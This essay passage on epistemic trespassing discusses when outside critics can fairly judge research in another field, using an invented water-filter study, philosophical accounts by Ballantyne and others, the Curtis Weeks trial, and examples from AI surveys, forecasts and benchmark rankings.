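Criticisms of method fall on a scale from content-neutral to domain-dependent. In another invented study, researchers compare 50 households that bought a water filter with 50 that did not. They report that a child had diarrhoea in the past month in 37 per cent of the households with filters and 60 per cent of those without. The table lists six possible objections, roughly in order of how much a critic needs to know about the subject.

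| Objection | How it applies to the filter study | Knowledge of the subject needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible arithmetic | 37 per cent of 50 households is 18.5 households | Almost none, beyond how many households answered |
| Analysis that nobody can reproduce | The published data and code give 44 per cent instead of 37 | Little to find the mismatch, more to explain it |
| False statistical assumption | The analysis treats neighbouring households as independent | Whether the infection spreads between neighbours |
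| Doubtful measurement | Parents' reports may leave out mild cases | What parents in the district count as diarrhoea |
| Unlisted confounder | Households that bought filters may also have better toilets | What else causes the disease, and who buys filters |
| Implausible result | Most of the difference is in rotavirus infections, but the virus is narrow enough to pass through the filter | The size of the virus, and whether the filter could stop it in some other way |

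Even checking the arithmetic depends on knowing how the researchers collected the data. If a paper reports 17 of 50 households with filters as 37 per cent, the figure is correct if four of them did not answer, because the percentage is then out of 46. When the code gives a different result from the published one, a specialist may recognize a legitimate step that the researchers forgot to describe and that a statistician would take for an error.

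Data can sometimes replace knowledge of the subject. A critic who doesn't know how the infection spreads can still check whether sick households cluster in the same villages. Measurement is harder to check this way. Any survey methodologist would suggest comparing the parents' reports with clinic records, but someone familiar with the district has to say whether families take a mildly ill child to a clinic.

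A critic needs to know about sanitation to name toilets as a confounder. The critic can then use the kind of calculation that Cornfield's team applied to smoking. The households without filters have about 1.6 times the risk. If the filter does nothing, poor toilets would have to be at least 1.6 times as common in those households to explain the whole difference. Someone who has visited the villages may know whether that is likely.

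A little knowledge can mislead a critic who finds a result implausible. Viruses can cling to larger particles, which the filter would stop, so the rotavirus result could be real. People also disagree about what is possible. Norton imagines a controlled study in which prayer appears to heal patients. A believer may accept divine intervention as the best explanation, while an atheist will suspect a hidden flaw in the design. They have the same data and the same rules of method, so they cannot settle their disagreement by statistical argument.

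The criticisms that need the least knowledge of the subject often reveal little about whether a study's conclusion is wrong. A reader can spot an impossible percentage without knowing the field, but it may be a misprint that doesn't affect the result. It takes more knowledge to see that better toilets could account for the whole apparent effect of a water filter.

### When is trespassing justified?

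Philosophers have approached the same problem by asking when experts may hold confident opinions outside their field. Ballantyne examines three defences that a trespasser might offer:

- The other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question.
- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question conclusively.
- The trespasser's skills work in the other field too.

He thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of these defences. A person can dismiss astrology as worthless, but outsiders can easily say the same of other fields, and it is hard for them to judge this reliably. Conclusive evidence is rare in a live dispute. Trespassers who claim that their skills transfer need a record of success in the new field, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz should be ready to perform some. Even then, they may lack the field's evidence.

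Methodologists can use the second defence when they point out an impossible average, because no fact about psychology could make it possible. When they point out a confounder, they usually have to rely on the third. A statistician who has worked in many fields has some record to point to, but it comes from working with insiders. Ballantyne recommends this kind of collaboration, in which a colleague from the other field tests the outsider's answer, but he recognizes that the outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague's views are representative.

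Ballantyne's principle is about experts who realize what they lack. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, looks for an explanation that also covers experts who never acknowledge trespassing. He argues that the wrong lies in misusing an expert's authority over non-experts, who are vulnerable because they cannot check what the expert tells them. On this view, the audience matters as well as the reasoning, so a statistician who sends a doubtful objection to the researchers puts fewer people at risk than one who announces it on television.

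The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes that experts who speak outside their field should say so whenever listeners might take them for experts on the topic, for example when a television interviewer asks a meteorologist how global warming affects marine life. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, accepts that a disclaimer may be enough in an interview but thinks it is not enough in court, because jurors may forget it after hours of testimony. The rules also require expert witnesses to be experts, so a judge who lets the witness continue seems to confirm the expertise that the witness has just denied.

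Satta's main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. The jury convicted him of attempted murder, although saliva does not transmit the virus. A psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, who had both read about AIDS on their own, testified that it could. A specialist who did research on HIV told the jury that nobody had shown such transmission. The psychologist and the surgeon may not have decided the case alone, because a physician who did specialize in infectious diseases had called the risk low but not zero.

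Under Satta's rule, the paediatrician in the Clark case should not have multiplied the probabilities, and a statistician who had not studied cot death should not have estimated the risk of a second one.

Levy and Varley are more willing to grant that trespassers have the skills and evidence, but they say a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. To them, deferring means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously, and being suitably cautious about dissent. They think this know-how comes from long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it. The outside analyst who refitted METR's time horizons, for example, had the statistical skill but did not first ask how METR had obtained its human times.

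A simple rule is to trust statisticians about statistics and subject experts about their subject. Some call it the *statistician's fallacy* to exempt statisticians from this rule because so many fields use statistics. The rule is sensible, but for a question that is both statistical and medical, such as whether two cot deaths are independent, it helps only if experts first separate the two parts.

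Readers who have to choose between the two experts face a similar problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that non-experts who try to work out which expert to believe are doing something close to trespassing themselves. A reader might distrust one expert because of a financial interest, but can't reliably judge whether the other expert's interests are less of a problem. This difficulty is serious when the experts disagree about a confounder, but matters much less when the criticism is that a reported percentage is impossible, because readers can check that for themselves.

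The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to the idea that anyone owns a field, arguing that in practice experts are the people whom their own community accepts as experts. Ballantyne presents the biologist Richard Dawkins as a trespasser on the philosophy of religion, but the post's readers pointed out that many scholars of religious studies consider philosophers of religion trespassers too. The objection matters for methodologists because a field whose members all make the same mistake may have no recognized expert to point it out. But it doesn't make outsiders right, and it is weakest where a field regularly tests its claims against results that its members can't control.

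### Three claims about AI

The same distinctions apply to claims about AI.

Suppose a survey reports that 46 per cent of AI engineers expect machines to do most of their work within five years, up from 40 per cent a year earlier. Each round had 300 respondents. Treating both as random samples, the standard error of the rise is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 300 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 300) = 0.040, or 4 percentage points

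The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change between the two survey rounds runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 14. Someone who doesn't know machine learning can conclude from this that the surveys do not establish a rise. But they need to ask an insider whether both rounds reached the same sort of engineer. They should also ask what engineers mean by "most of their work", which could be writing code or deciding what to build.

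Other claims extend a curve to forecast what AI will do. Curves that fit the past about equally well can give very different forecasts, as in the dispute over *AI 2027*, so an outsider may conclude that the fit alone does not favour any of them. As with Norton's curves, choosing between them depends on facts about what is growing. The outsider has to ask whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next, as in exponential growth, and whether something such as the supply of chips will slow progress.

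Finally, suppose that a website ranks model A above model B because A has the higher average on two tests.

| | Programming test | Law test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| **Model B** | 76 | 72 | 74 |

B moves into first place if the law test counts for more than about 54 per cent of the total. Anyone can calculate this and see that the ranking depends on the weights. A law firm would care more about the law test, but it should first ask a lawyer whether the questions resemble its work. The firm also needs someone who knows how companies train and test models to check whether the questions were in the training data and whether both models had the same number of attempts.

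### Why famous cases mislead

Well-known disputes can't show how often outside critics are right, because correct and mistaken criticisms may not be equally likely to become famous. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 criticisms and 300 are right. If 5 per cent of the correct criticisms and 1 per cent of the mistaken ones become famous, there will be 15 famous successes and 7 famous failures. The critics would be right in 68 per cent of the famous cases but only 30 per cent of all cases.

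The bias can also be in the opposite direction. People remember Fisher's mistake about smoking and Pauling's about vitamin C partly because both men were already famous. Andrés Navas was right about the positivity ratio in 2011, but even the critics who later made the same case in a psychology journal had not heard of him. Researchers may also correct an error after a private email, or persuade the critic that there was no error, and neither exchange is counted.

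A fairer count would start from a complete list, such as every critical comment submitted to a group of journals over ten years, including those the editors rejected. Judges would then have to decide which comments were right, preferably without knowing who wrote them. Some kinds would be much easier to judge than others. The judges could confirm in a minute that a reported average was impossible, but it took decades to find a gene of the kind Fisher had proposed and measure its effect. If they counted only the comments they could settle, they would mostly be counting objections that need little knowledge of the subject.
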